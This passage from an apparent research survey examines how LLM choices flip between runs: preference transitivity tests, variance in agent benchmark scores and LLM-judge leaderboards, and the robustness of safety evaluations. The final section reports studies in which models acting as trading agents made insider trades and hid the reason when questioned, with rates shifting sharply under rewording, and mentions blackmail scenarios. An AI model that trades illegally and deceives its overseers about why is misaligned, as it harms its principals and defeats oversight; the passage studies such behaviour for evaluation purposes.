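| Probability of the eventual move before the added sentence | Cases where the favoured move switched to the suggested one |
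|---|---|
| Below 0.7 | 100% |
| 0.7 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90.0% |
| 0.95 or above | 62.5% |

These switches are not flips in the sense used here, because the added sentence is not a trivial perturbation. It is a claim, placed in the model's own reasoning, that the model has looked at the grid again and that "the correct move here is", for example, up. If the claim were true, the model would be right to switch.

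A neutral sentence of similar form that named no move is a better test of instability, and it changed the favoured move in 9.6% of cases. Most of the switches therefore came from the content of the endorsing sentence rather than from the interruption.

In the table, the model switches less often when it is more confident, but this may be mostly because its reasoning is further along. Confidence rises as the reasoning goes on. By the time the model is 95% sure, it has usually written a long argument for its move, and one contrary sentence may have less effect. The correlation between confidence and switching was −0.42, but it fell to −0.18 after the researchers controlled for position in the reasoning. The smaller correlation is still statistically significant but accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the rankings.

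The results come from one model in one maze. They also don't show how often the model would have returned to its original move if it had kept reasoning, because the researchers forced a choice right after the added sentence.

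## Whether unstable choices are noise around one ranking

Suppose an agent picks the Aeris headphones in 50 of 100 runs and the Voltic in the rest. Random utility models explain this split as noise around two equal values, but other processes can also produce it. These explanations imply different results when a tester changes the price, the order or the question.

| Explanation | What the agent does | What a tester should see |
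|---|---|---|
| Indifference with noise | Values both products equally and wavers at random | A small price cut on either product raises its share at once |
| Positional rule | Takes the first-listed product unless the other is clearly better | The split is even only because the tester shows both orders equally often |
| Conflicting rankings | Clearly prefers the Aeris in some runs and the Voltic in others | A small price cut changes few choices, and choices among three products may form a cycle |
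| Incomparability | Has no ranking of these two products | A small price cut does not settle the choice, although the agent prefers the cheaper of two identical products |
| No stable preference | Gives answers that depend on the form of the question | Choices, prices and scores imply different orderings |

How much a flipped choice matters depends on why the agent flips. An agent that is indifferent between two options loses nothing by its own values when its choice flips. If the agent instead uses conflicting rankings in different runs, the value gap between the options can be zero on average but large in every run, so about half of its choices are clearly wrong by the ranking it uses in the other half.

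### The case for one noisy ranking

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, provide the main evidence that a model's choices follow a single ranking. They gave 23 models pairs from a list of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, and asked which outcome each model would prefer. They generally asked each question ten times in each order at temperature 1. They then fitted a version of Thurstone's model in which every outcome x has a typical value μ(x) and its own amount of noise σ(x):

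P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²))

The fitted values predicted held-out choices more accurately for larger models. Larger models also produced fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, while random choices would produce cycles in 25%. Translating the questions, rewording them or relabelling the options had little effect on the fitted values for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

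These results show that the models have a broad ordering of outcomes, but they are weaker evidence about near-ties. The outcomes range from receiving a parrot to saving a child from a terminal illness, so most random triples probably contain outcomes that differ greatly in value. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* that people's violations of transitivity concentrate among items of nearly equal value. The results are also limited to models from 2023 and 2024.

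Mazeika and colleagues interpret positional choices as a way of expressing indifference. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" in both orders. It chose the money in both orders when the amount was $10,000, and the car when it was $1,000. Counting "A" in both orders as an even split also made the fitted values better at predicting other choices.

This is good evidence that a positional rule can coexist with an orderly ranking. It does not show that GPT-4o was exactly indifferent at $3,000, because a fragile preference would produce the same answers. The three amounts are also too far apart to locate the indifference point.

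### A test for a single ranking

If an agent has one noisy ranking, its choices on different pairs have to fit together. Suppose it picks A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity then requires that

P(A over C) ≥ max(P(A over B), P(B over C))

For example, if A beats B in 70% of runs and B beats C in 80%, A must beat C in at least 80%. With softmax noise, A would beat C in about 90%. If A beats C in only 60% of runs, the agent violates the condition, although the ranking A, B, C still matches the majority choice on every pair. If A beats C in only 30%, the majority choices form a cycle.

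The condition holds whenever the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every option. The chance of choosing the better option then depends only on the value gap and never falls as the gap grows. The gap between A and C is the sum of the gaps between A and B and between B and C, so it is at least as large as either. The condition still holds with a constant bonus for the first position if the tester averages both orders, because the average share of choices going to the better option still rises with the gap.

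*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested seven open models on four tasks. The models had to say which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a self-driving car should sacrifice, which of two US cities had more people, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, giving 1,225 pairs. The models saw every pair in four wordings and both orders, with random letters as labels, and answered each version repeatedly.

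The researchers measured how far, on average, choices fell short of the condition. Chance alone produces some shortfall, so they simulated 1,000 data sets in which an item's chance of winning depended only on the gap between its overall win rate and its rival's. The real shortfall was larger than chance could explain for nearly every combination of model and task. In one example, gpt-oss-20b chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

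The violations remained when Chawla and colleagues analysed each wording and order separately. This rules out differences between wordings as the only cause, but is a weaker check on position bias. Suppose A, B and C are worth 0, 0.75 and 1.5 logits, each pair is listed in alphabetical order, and being listed first adds 1 logit. Under greedy decoding, the agent chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, even though it has only one ranking. The data averaged over both orders are therefore better evidence against position bias.

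The violations rule out a single ranking with independent, equally distributed noise, but not the model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted, in which some outcomes have more noise than others. Correlated noise can also cause violations, and Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish it from conflicting rankings. Suppose A and B are similar products whose errors have a correlation of 0.9, while C's errors are independent. If A leads B by half a standard deviation of the noise and B leads C by the same amount, A beats B 87% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, but A beats C only 76% of the time.

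Majority cycles are harder to explain as noise around one ranking. With normally distributed noise, the option with the higher typical value wins more than half the time, even if the noise is correlated or differs between options. A cycle like the one with the athlete, the executive and the old woman is therefore stronger evidence against a single ranking than a shortfall is.

The violations were often small. Within a single wording and order, the average shortfall beyond chance was usually below 4 percentage points. One noisy ranking may still be a good enough approximation to predict most choices.

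### Several rankings in one model

A group's majority preferences can form a cycle even if each member has a consistent ranking. Suppose a third of voters rank three options, from best to worst, A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A.

Chawla and colleagues propose that something similar happens inside a language model, which learns from text by millions of people with incompatible values. Their mixture model first draws ranking k with probability πₖ. It then picks item i over item j with probability

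Pₖ(i over j) = αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) / (1 + exp(−(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ)))

Here, θᵢₖ is the value of item i in ranking k, and αₖ is the share of choices the model makes by a coin toss. The rest of the formula is softmax with two options, which statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model.

The study reports an effective number of rankings, which gives less weight to rankings the model rarely uses. Two equally common rankings count as 2, while a 90–10 split between two rankings counts as about 1.4. The table shows three of the seven models.

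| Model | Moral choices | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |

One ranking was enough in eight of the 28 combinations of model and task. In most combinations, the mixture predicted choices on held-out pairs at least as well as a single ranking did. It helped most with moral choices and half-lives.

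Different rankings can reflect different values. Among human answers to the moral dilemmas, the most common ranking (59% weight) favored protecting children and pregnant women, while another (26% weight) favored protecting doctors and executives. Gemma 4 31B's single ranking resembled the most common human one.

On factual questions, several rankings are more likely to reflect patchy knowledge than conflicting values. Denver is the 19th-largest US city, but DeepSeek-R1 14B placed it 41st in its most common ranking and third in two others, which had a combined weight of 41%. Finding several rankings is therefore not enough to show that a model has conflicting values.

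The mixture also leaves some violations unexplained. One ranking was enough for Gemma 4 31B's moral choices, but they still violated strong stochastic transitivity. One was also enough for OLMo 3 7B's half-life choices, but their shortfall of 7.7 percentage points beyond chance was among the largest. Chawla and colleagues have no independent evidence that the inferred rankings exist inside the models.

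A tester could look for such evidence by asking a model for several choices in the same conversation. If a model draws one ranking per conversation, its choices within a conversation should agree with one another more than choices from separate conversations do. The tester would have to rule out the simpler possibility that the model keeps its later choices consistent with its earlier ones.

### The small-improvement test

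Philosophers use small improvements to test whether two options are equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives an example from Joseph Raz. Someone could do well either in law or as a professional clarinettist, and neither career seems better. If the two were equally good, a slightly better legal career would be better than the musical one, but intuitively it is not.

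Ruth Chang, another philosopher, calls this the Small Improvement Argument. If A+ is a slightly improved version of A, the argument is:

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. Therefore, A and B are not equally good either.

Chang argues that two options can be comparable even when neither is better and they are not equal. She calls such options "on a par". Critics reply that it may be vague which option is better, or that one is better but people don't know which.

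Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, describes the same pattern in preferences and calls it insensitivity to mild sweetening. Someone may prefer A+ to A and B+ to B, but have no preference between A+ and B or between A and B+. This version is easier to apply to an agent because a tester can observe choices without deciding which option is really better.

A tester could apply the test to the headphones with a fine price sweep. The tester would first find a price at which the agent splits evenly between the Aeris and the Voltic, then lower the price of the Aeris a dollar at a time, running each price many times in both orders. The tester also has to check that such small price differences affect the agent's choices. Suppose the agent chooses an Aeris at $125 over an identical one at $130 in 80% of runs. If the Aeris and the Voltic were tied at $130 and the noise were the same, the agent should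 also choose the $125 Aeris over the Voltic about 80% of the time. If the split stays at 50%, the two products were not simply tied.

Noise makes the result harder to interpret. Descriptions of identical products probably share most of their errors, which cancel out in a comparison, while descriptions of different products share fewer. Suppose the errors have a correlation of 0.9 for identical products and zero for different ones. A price cut that gets a product chosen over an identical one 80% of the time would then get it chosen over a different but equally valued one only about 60% of the time. A weaker response than expected is therefore compatible with an ordinary tie.

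Conflicting rankings can make the curve almost flat. Suppose the agent has a 95% chance of choosing the Aeris in half of its runs and a 95% chance of choosing the Voltic in the other half. A price cut that adds 0.4 logits to the Aeris then raises its overall share from 50% to only 52%. If the agent had one softmax ranking with the products tied, the same cut would raise the share to 60%. About 100 runs are typically enough to distinguish 60% from an even split, but distinguishing 52% takes about 2,500.

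A positional rule can also produce a flat stretch under greedy decoding. GPT-4o might answer "A" for every amount between $2,500 and $5,000 because its bias toward the first position outweighs the difference in value. If position bias is the only cause, the averaged share at temperature 1 should rise gradually with the amount.

Even if the curve is flat with sampling, the agent may be able to compare the products but lack information about the user. Critics of Chang's argument similarly say that people lack information about the options. If the agent chooses consistently once the user says that battery life matters more than weight, the missing information probably caused the flat curve.

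### Choosing and pricing

People often prefer a bet with a high chance of a small prize to one with a low chance of a large prize, but ask for more money to sell the riskier one. Language models can show the same reversal. A business's agent might recommend calling the safer of two sales leads first but assign a higher dollar value to the riskier one.

Noise alone produces some disagreement between choices and prices. If an agent chooses the safer bet in 60% of runs and prices it higher in 60% of separate runs, the two methods disagree 48% of the time, although the agent usually favours the safer bet under both. But if it chooses the safer bet in 80% of runs and prices it higher in only 30%, at least half of the pairs must conflict, however the tester matches choice runs with pricing runs.

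Ford and colleagues compared two ways of asking for prices. They gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, a description of a user's preferences and asked about flights, apartments and hotels. In one version, they asked for the most the user would pay for an item. In the other, they asked how much one offer's price would have to change for the user to be indifferent between it and another offer.

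The two methods should agree if a single set of dollar values lies behind the answers. If the user would pay at most $300 for one flight and $360 for another, and both cost $250, the user should become indifferent when the price of the better flight rises by $60. Ford and colleagues asked each question 15 times and tested the averages, so sampling noise alone could not explain a significant mismatch. The two methods differed significantly in 42% to 88% of comparisons, depending on the model. Even the best-fitting dollar values typically missed the average answers by 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments, and by 19% to 45% for hotels.

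However, the two methods clearly favoured opposite offers in only one to six of the 48 comparisons per model, so the dollar amounts were much less consistent than the direction of preference. The study did not include simple choices between two options. The paper raises the same question about judges that score answers separately or compare them in pairs, but does not test it.

Abels and colleagues found larger differences between stand-alone choices and choices in games. In 15 stand-alone tasks, three models without special instructions gave about equal weight to their own earnings and their partner's, but in the games they gave almost no weight to the partner's earnings. The difference remained in the last round, when the models had no later rounds to plan for, so poor planning cannot be the only cause.

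Older evidence also supports the view that models lack stable preferences. *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking* (2024) reports that models' pairwise preferences often formed cycles and that adding or removing an irrelevant option changed their rankings. But Abels and colleagues fitted a model to choices in one game, and it was useful for predicting choices in another. A complete lack of stable preferences would not explain that result. Preferences may be fairly stable within one kind of task and change between kinds.

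### Habits and lapses

An agent's previous action can also influence its next choice. Abels and colleagues allow for this by adding a repetition bias b to the logit of the previous action. With random lapses included and the parts of their model that describe planning left out, the probability of action a is

P(a) = (1 − ε) × exp(βQ(a) + bR(a)) / Σ exp(βQ(a′) + bR(a′)) + ε/n

where Q(a) is the value of the action, β is the precision, and R(a) is 1 for the previous action and 0 for any other. The lapse rate is ε, n is the number of available actions, and the sum runs over all of them.

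Suppose an agent values the Aeris and the Voltic equally, has a repetition bias of 1 and lapses 5% of the time. If it bought the Voltic last time, it has a 72% chance of buying it again. A tester who ignores the repetition bias could mistake this for a preference for the Voltic. A negative bias makes the agent tend to switch, which could look like indifference.

The full model predicted held-out choices better than one that fitted only preferences and assumed nearly perfect decisions. But Abels and colleagues removed the sources of imperfect choice together, so the comparison does not show the separate effects of repetition and lapses. A tester could measure repetition directly by offering the agent the same two products in every run, with the Aeris as the previous purchase in half of the runs and the Voltic in the other half.

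## What flips do to agent benchmarks and judge leaderboards

An agent may take dozens of steps to fix a bug or file an expense claim, and it can flip at any of them. Suppose each of 50 steps has a 2% chance of differing from the same step in an earlier run. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one flip is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

If each step is 98% stable and the steps are independent, about 64% of 50-step runs contain a flip. Steps in real runs are not independent, because an early flip changes the input to every later step.

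Many flips do not change the result, because there is often more than one way to finish a task. In *CUA-Speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra clean up a column of film titles in a spreadsheet five times. In one run the model entered separate formulas for successive rows, while in another it filled the whole column with a single formula. The runs took between two and seven batches of actions, but all five earned full marks. If only one flip in ten changes the result, the share of 50-step runs with such a flip falls from 64% to about 10%.

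*SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 106 long tasks in business software, such as accounting and customer-record systems, and counted a task as complete only if every checkpoint passed. If each of N checkpoints passes independently with probability p, the chance of completing the task is p^N. With 12 checkpoints that each pass 95% of the time, that chance is 54%.

A single mistake can also make an agent fail several checkpoints. In one task, Claude Opus 4.6 recorded a client as an individual instead of a company. The checkpoint for the client record was worth one point out of 33, but the model lost ten points because the invoices and payment were then attached to the wrong customer.

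One run cannot show whether the agent would make the same mistake again. Shi and colleagues also gave four models three attempts at each task. Counting partial credit, the best of three scored about 8 percentage points higher than a single attempt, so some failures did not recur on every attempt.

### How much a score varies between runs

Let pᵢ be the chance that an agent solves task i in one run. The result is 1 with probability pᵢ and 0 otherwise, so its variance is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). A benchmark score is the sum of these results divided by the number of tasks, N. If the results of different tasks are independent, their variances add up, and dividing the sum by N divides its variance by N²:

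variance of the score = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / N²

Suppose a benchmark has 500 tasks, and the agent solves 100 of them half the time and the rest always or never. Each borderline task adds 0.25 to the variance of the number solved, and the others add nothing. The variance of the fraction solved is therefore 25/500² = 0.0001, which gives a standard deviation of one percentage point. Two runs of the same agent would differ by two points or more nearly one time in five.

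An agent's average score does not show how much its score varies between runs. On a 500-task benchmark, an agent that always solves the same 250 tasks scores exactly 50% in every run. An agent that solves each task half the time also averages 50%, but its score has a standard deviation of 2.2 points across runs.

The formula also links scores to flip rates. Two runs disagree on task i with probability 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), so if F is the average flip rate across tasks,

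variance of the score = F / (2N)

In the example, F is 10%. Two runs disagree on about 50 tasks, but most of these disagreements cancel out in the score.

### 60,000 runs of coding agents

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this variation on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. The agent edits the code, and automated tests check whether it has fixed the problem. They used three open models with two scaffolds, the programs that pass a model's commands to tools and return the output. They ran each of the six combinations ten times at its usual temperature and ten times at temperature zero, making 60,000 attempts in total.

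The gap between the best and worst of ten identical runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. For example, Qwen3-32B with the R2E-Gym scaffold scored between 21.4% and 26.4% at its usual temperature. Two randomly chosen runs differ by less, about 1.7 points on average at the study's median standard deviation of 1.5 points. By the formula above, this standard deviation corresponds to a flip rate of about 22%, so two runs with similar scores may disagree on more than 100 of the 500 issues.

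The table shows the average score for each combination, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

| Model and scaffold | Usual temperature | Temperature zero |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4% (0.7) | 16.4% (1.2) |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9% (1.4) | 22.3% (1.8) |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4% (1.0) | 20.4% (1.0) |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% (1.5) | 19.2% (1.5) |
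| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% (1.1) | 63.8% (1.6) |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9% (1.5) | 35.4% (1.7) |

Temperature zero did not make any combination more stable. The standard deviation stayed the same in two and rose in four, but the increases may be due to chance, since an estimate from ten runs can easily be off by a quarter. Rounding on the server still causes flips at this setting. Temperature zero also cut DeepSWE-preview's average score by 11 to 15 points.

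The runs usually diverged within the first 1% of their text. With DeepSWE-preview and nano-agent, the median first difference came at token 5 at temperature 1 and at token 56 at temperature 0.

Bjarnason and colleagues trace one such split in a task from Django, a web framework. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero produced the same first 93 tokens. One then continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class", and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file and later inserted the new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched a whole directory and solved the task.

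In this example, a small difference in wording preceded a different outcome, but the wording may not have caused it. The first run found the right file and only later made the mistake that caused it to fail. A better test would restart the agent many times from each of the two sentences and compare the success rates. Bjarnason and colleagues also expect longer tasks to vary more, but they did not test this directly.

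### Best-case and worst-case success

Two measures show how much an agent's success depends on luck. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. When k is 1, both equal the average score. If an agent has made m attempts at a task and c succeeded, the estimates for that task are

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

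where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The benchmark figure is the average over tasks. For example, if five of ten attempts succeed, pass@2 is 1 − 10/45 = 78% and pass^2 is 10/45 = 22%.

Pass@k is useful when something can pick out the successful attempt, as a good set of tests can for code. Pass^k matters more when the agent acts directly, for example by sending a payment, and nobody will pick the best of several attempts.

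DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym solved 34.4% of issues on average. It solved 52.9% in at least one of five attempts (pass@5) and 15.5% in all five (pass^5). On the other 37% or so, some attempts succeeded and others failed.

### Fewer borderline tasks, steadier scores

*AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) tests coding assistants on everyday work. It pairs 16 tasks with two simulated users, one neutral and one rude, to give 32 test cases. The researchers ran GLM-5.1 five times on each case. They chose a mid-range model because it was likely to reveal variation. GLM-5.1 passed the formal checks in all five runs on 15 cases, failed all five on one, and passed some runs and failed others on the remaining 16.

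This barely affected the overall score, which had a standard deviation of only 0.94 points out of 100 across the five runs. But the score averages the pass rate with five ratings from an LLM judge, so the pass rate counts for only a sixth of it. Applying the variance formula to the 32 cases gives a standard deviation of about 6 points for the pass rate alone.

GPT-6 Astra was much more consistent. Aggarwal and colleagues ran it with five seeds at low reasoning effort on 50 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary desktop work. It received the same score in all five runs on 48 tasks. It failed the remaining two in the first run and completed them in the other four. Its average score, with partial credit, was 90.8%, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points across runs.

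The next table compares four agents on full success, without partial credit.

| Agent and benchmark | Average pass rate | Pass@5 | Pass^5 | Tasks with mixed results in five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym, SWE-bench Verified | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% | 37% |
| Devstral-2 with nano-agent, SWE-bench Verified | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% | 27% |
| GLM-5.1, AgentLens | 72.5% | 96.9% | 46.9% | 50% |
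| GPT-6 Astra, OSWorld subset | 87.2% | 88.0% | 84.0% | 4% |

The benchmarks differ as well as the models, so the table doesn't show that newer models are generally steadier. GPT-6 Astra scores close to the maximum on these tasks, so there are few it might pass on one run and fail on another. Its results were still mixed on five of the 50 tasks when the researchers gave it a faster connection to the desktop. An agent that fails nearly every task also has a stable score. No model completed more than 4% of the SaaS-Bench tasks, so the completion rate had little room to vary, even though partial scores rose noticeably with extra attempts.

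A stable score can mean that the agent is reliable, or that the benchmark is far too easy or too hard for it. The score may vary again on a harder benchmark.

### How many runs a comparison needs

If two agents each complete n runs, and each agent's score has standard deviation σ between runs, the difference between their averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference Δ at the usual 5% significance level, Δ must be about 2.8 standard errors. Solving for n gives

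n ≈ 16σ² / Δ²

Halving the difference therefore quadruples the number of runs. Bjarnason and colleagues give the following numbers of runs per agent for the smallest, median and largest standard deviations they observed.

| Real improvement | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

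With the median standard deviation, detecting a 2-point improvement takes nine runs of each agent, or 4,500 attempts per agent on SWE-bench Verified. A single run is enough to detect a 10-point improvement if the standard deviation is already known.

Ranking agents on a single task can take far more runs, because there are no other tasks to average over. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, had coding agents improve a program that predicts whether a flight will leave late. They scored each final program by the chance that it ranked a late flight above an on-time one. In the main experiment, they ran each combination of three agents and two open models 52 times. The six average scores spanned 0.0095, less than the typical standard deviation within a single combination, 0.0107.

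If a team compared two of these agents on the same model with three runs each, the weaker one would come out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimate that reliably detecting the largest differences between agents would take about 39 to 113 runs of each, depending on the model. Three runs can still be enough to get a good result. Keeping the best of three attempts, after discarding any that broke the task's data rules, produced a clearly better program.

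More runs on the same tasks also cannot show how an agent would do on other tasks. Suppose that, in the earlier example, the agent always solves 200 of the 500 tasks, never solves another 200, and solves the remaining 100 half the time. If the 500 are a random sample of similar tasks, the standard deviation of the score is 2.0 points from the choice of tasks and 1.0 point from rerunning. Because variances add, the total is √(2.0² + 1.0²) = 2.2 points, which unlimited reruns would reduce only to 2.0.

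### Judges that disagree with themselves

LLM judges can flip their verdicts even when the answers they compare stay the same. In two pilot studies, *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 as judges comparing the answers of two smaller models. The judges ran at temperature zero and saw each comparison ten times in the same order. Two runs of the same judge disagreed on about 3% to 8% of all comparisons. On close calls, meaning comparisons where the judge changed its verdict at least once, the rate was about 30% to 38%.

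The second figure is high partly because of how Ayyagari selected the close calls. If a judge picks one answer in *a* of ten runs and the other in the rest, *a*(10 − *a*) of the 45 pairs of runs disagree. One dissenting verdict gives 9/45, or 20%, and an even split gives 56%. If every split from 1–9 to 9–1 were equally common, the average would be 41%. The share of comparisons on which the judge's verdict changes at all is therefore more informative.

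In the main study, four judges compared the answers of ten models with those of a fixed reference model on two benchmarks, Arena-Hard (500 prompts) and AlpacaEval 2 (805 prompts). Gemini 2.5 Pro gave inconsistent verdicts on 12.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons. The table shows how often two runs of the same judge disagreed, and how often they put different models in the top five.

| Judge | Flip rate, Arena-Hard | Flip rate, AlpacaEval 2 | Pairs of runs with a different top five, Arena-Hard |
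|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 36–56%, depending on how ties are broken |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not completed | 53% |

The least steady judge flipped about 40 times as often as the steadiest. Some of this gap may come from caching, where a server returns a stored answer instead of running the model again. Ayyagari did not disable caching, so the true flip rates may be higher, and caching may have affected some judges more than others.

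Haiku's results show that a very stable judge can still produce an unstable ranking. Two models were nearly tied for fifth place, so a few flips among 5,000 comparisons were enough to swap them.

### Why most of the ranking survives

With Gemini, the study's main judge, the top model, top three and top five were the same in all ten runs on both benchmarks. No model switched between beating the reference model and losing to it.

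By the variance formula, a flip rate of 4.94% over 500 prompts gives a model's win rate a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points between runs, so flips are unlikely to reverse a lead of several points.

Very small leads can reverse from one run to the next. On AlpacaEval 2, Llama 4 Maverick had a win rate of 39.6% and Llama 3.3 70B had 39.3%. If both have the average flip rate, the formula predicts that their order will reverse in roughly a third of runs. With Gemini as the judge, it reversed in four of ten runs.

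However, a ranking that repeats on the same prompts might still change with new ones. To separate the two sources of noise, Ayyagari repeatedly drew a new set of prompts from the original set, so that some appeared more than once and others not at all, and picked one of the ten judge runs at random for each prompt. Two neighbouring models counted as distinguishable only if the higher-ranked one stayed ahead in at least 95% of 20,000 such draws.

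With Gemini judging Arena-Hard, six of the nine neighbouring pairs in the ranking were indistinguishable, whether both the prompts and the judge run varied or only the prompts did. Varying only the judge run left three pairs indistinguishable. Across all the judges and benchmarks, adding judge noise to prompt noise made at most one more pair indistinguishable, so a perfectly repeatable judge would still leave most of the uncertainty.

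When Gemini is the judge, its flips account for only about a tenth of the variance in a 50% win rate measured on 500 prompts, which has a total standard deviation of 2.2 points. Doubling the number of prompts would halve the variance, while running the judge twice on each prompt would reduce it by only about 5%. Leaderboard operators with money for more judge calls should usually spend it on new prompts, after enough reruns to measure the judge's flip rate.

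Changing the judge can affect the ranking more than rerunning the same one. On Arena-Hard, Gemini and the two Sonnet judges disagreed on the order of 18% to 29% of model pairs, although a length limit cut off about 13% of the answers, which may have affected the judges differently. Ayyagari also tested 15 expected orderings, such as a newer model beating its predecessor. Twelve held in every Gemini run, but only eight held in every run of every judge. Rerunning Gemini alone would not have revealed the four that failed only with another judge. It also would not reveal a position bias, because the reference answer always came first.

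Individual verdicts need more repetition than rankings because rankings average over many prompts. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of similarly good answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict on the same pair. When the same judges scored each answer separately, the average scores for the two sets of answers differed by no more than chance would explain. On average, it took 11 votes for the majority to have a 95% chance of matching the 50-vote result.

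These figures apply to pairs chosen to be close, at temperature 1. Yagubyan also shuffled the order between repeats, so the figures include order effects as well as random variation.

### What a report should state

A score is hard to interpret without the number of runs behind it. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend several runs per task, with the number chosen according to the smallest improvement that matters, and Ayyagari recommends at least five reruns of a judge. Evaluators should also report which part of the process they repeated. Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, retrained computer-use agents several times and found that most of the variation came from the choice of training data and from differences between training runs, which rerunning the finished agent would not reveal. In their setting, a typical improvement measured from one training run would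 have the wrong sign about a third of the time.

The report should give an interval and explain what it covers. Devstral-2's average of 63.5% over ten runs has a 95% interval of about ±0.8 points for performance on the same 500 issues, but about ±3.7 points for performance on similar issues, treating the 500 as a random sample. A reader who sees only the first interval could easily put too much trust in a 2-point lead.

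Comparisons between two systems should use an interval for the difference, calculated task by task. Both systems face the same tasks, so part of the variation in difficulty cancels out. Checking whether their separate intervals overlap ignores this shared variation and, as Ayyagari points out, makes too many systems look tied.

Evaluators should also report what changed between runs, because each kind of change tests something different. Rerunning with new seeds measures only random variation. In tests by Faghih and colleagues, rewording usually changed more answers than rerunning did, so a narrow interval from reruns alone can understate the uncertainty.

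Finally, the results for each task in each run are worth publishing alongside the average, so that readers can calculate pass@k, pass^k and paired differences, and look for borderline tasks. Five runs are enough to estimate how many tasks are borderline, but not to be sure whether a particular task is. An agent that fails a task five times in a row could still have a success rate of more than 40% on that task.

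## Whether safety findings survive small changes

Many flips cancel out in a benchmark score because it averages over many tasks, but a safety finding often rests on a single scenario. Researchers repeatedly run a scenario in which a model could do something harmful, such as blackmail a manager, and report how often it does. Other tests count how often a model refuses harmful requests. Readers usually take the resulting rate as a fact about how the model behaves in situations of that kind. That holds only if the rate stays roughly the same when someone else rewords the scenario.

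### One scenario in 36 wordings

*Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* (Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, 2023) describes a scenario of this kind. The model acts as a trading agent for a struggling firm. A colleague tips it off about an unannounced merger and adds that management would be unhappy about trading on inside information. GPT-4 often made the trade anyway and hid the reason when questioned.

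*Minor Wording Changes, Major Shifts in AI Behavior* (Henselmans and Prinzhorn, 2025) repeated the test with 36 reformulations. Some changed only names or punctuation, while others rewrote the whole scenario. Each version was run 300 times at temperature 0.7 on seven models. GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b and Claude Sonnet 4 always refused to make the illegal trade. Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V3.1, Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen3-235B made it under some wordings, and three of these four went from making it in 0% of runs under one wording to between 70% and 88% under another.

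Changing only the name of the firm had a large effect on Llama 3.3 70B:

| Firm's name | Runs with an illegal trade | Odds of an illegal trade |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix Asset Management | 88.3% | 7.5 to 1 |
| WhiteStone Inc | 77.3% | 3.4 to 1 |
| Granite Capital | 53.0% | 1.1 to 1 |
| Meridian Partners | 43.0% | 0.75 to 1 |

The name changes are cleaner evidence than the full rewrites, because some rewrites changed more than the style. In one, the tip comes from "a contact" instead of "a reliable source", and the announcement is due the next day. These details could reasonably make the trade more or less tempting.

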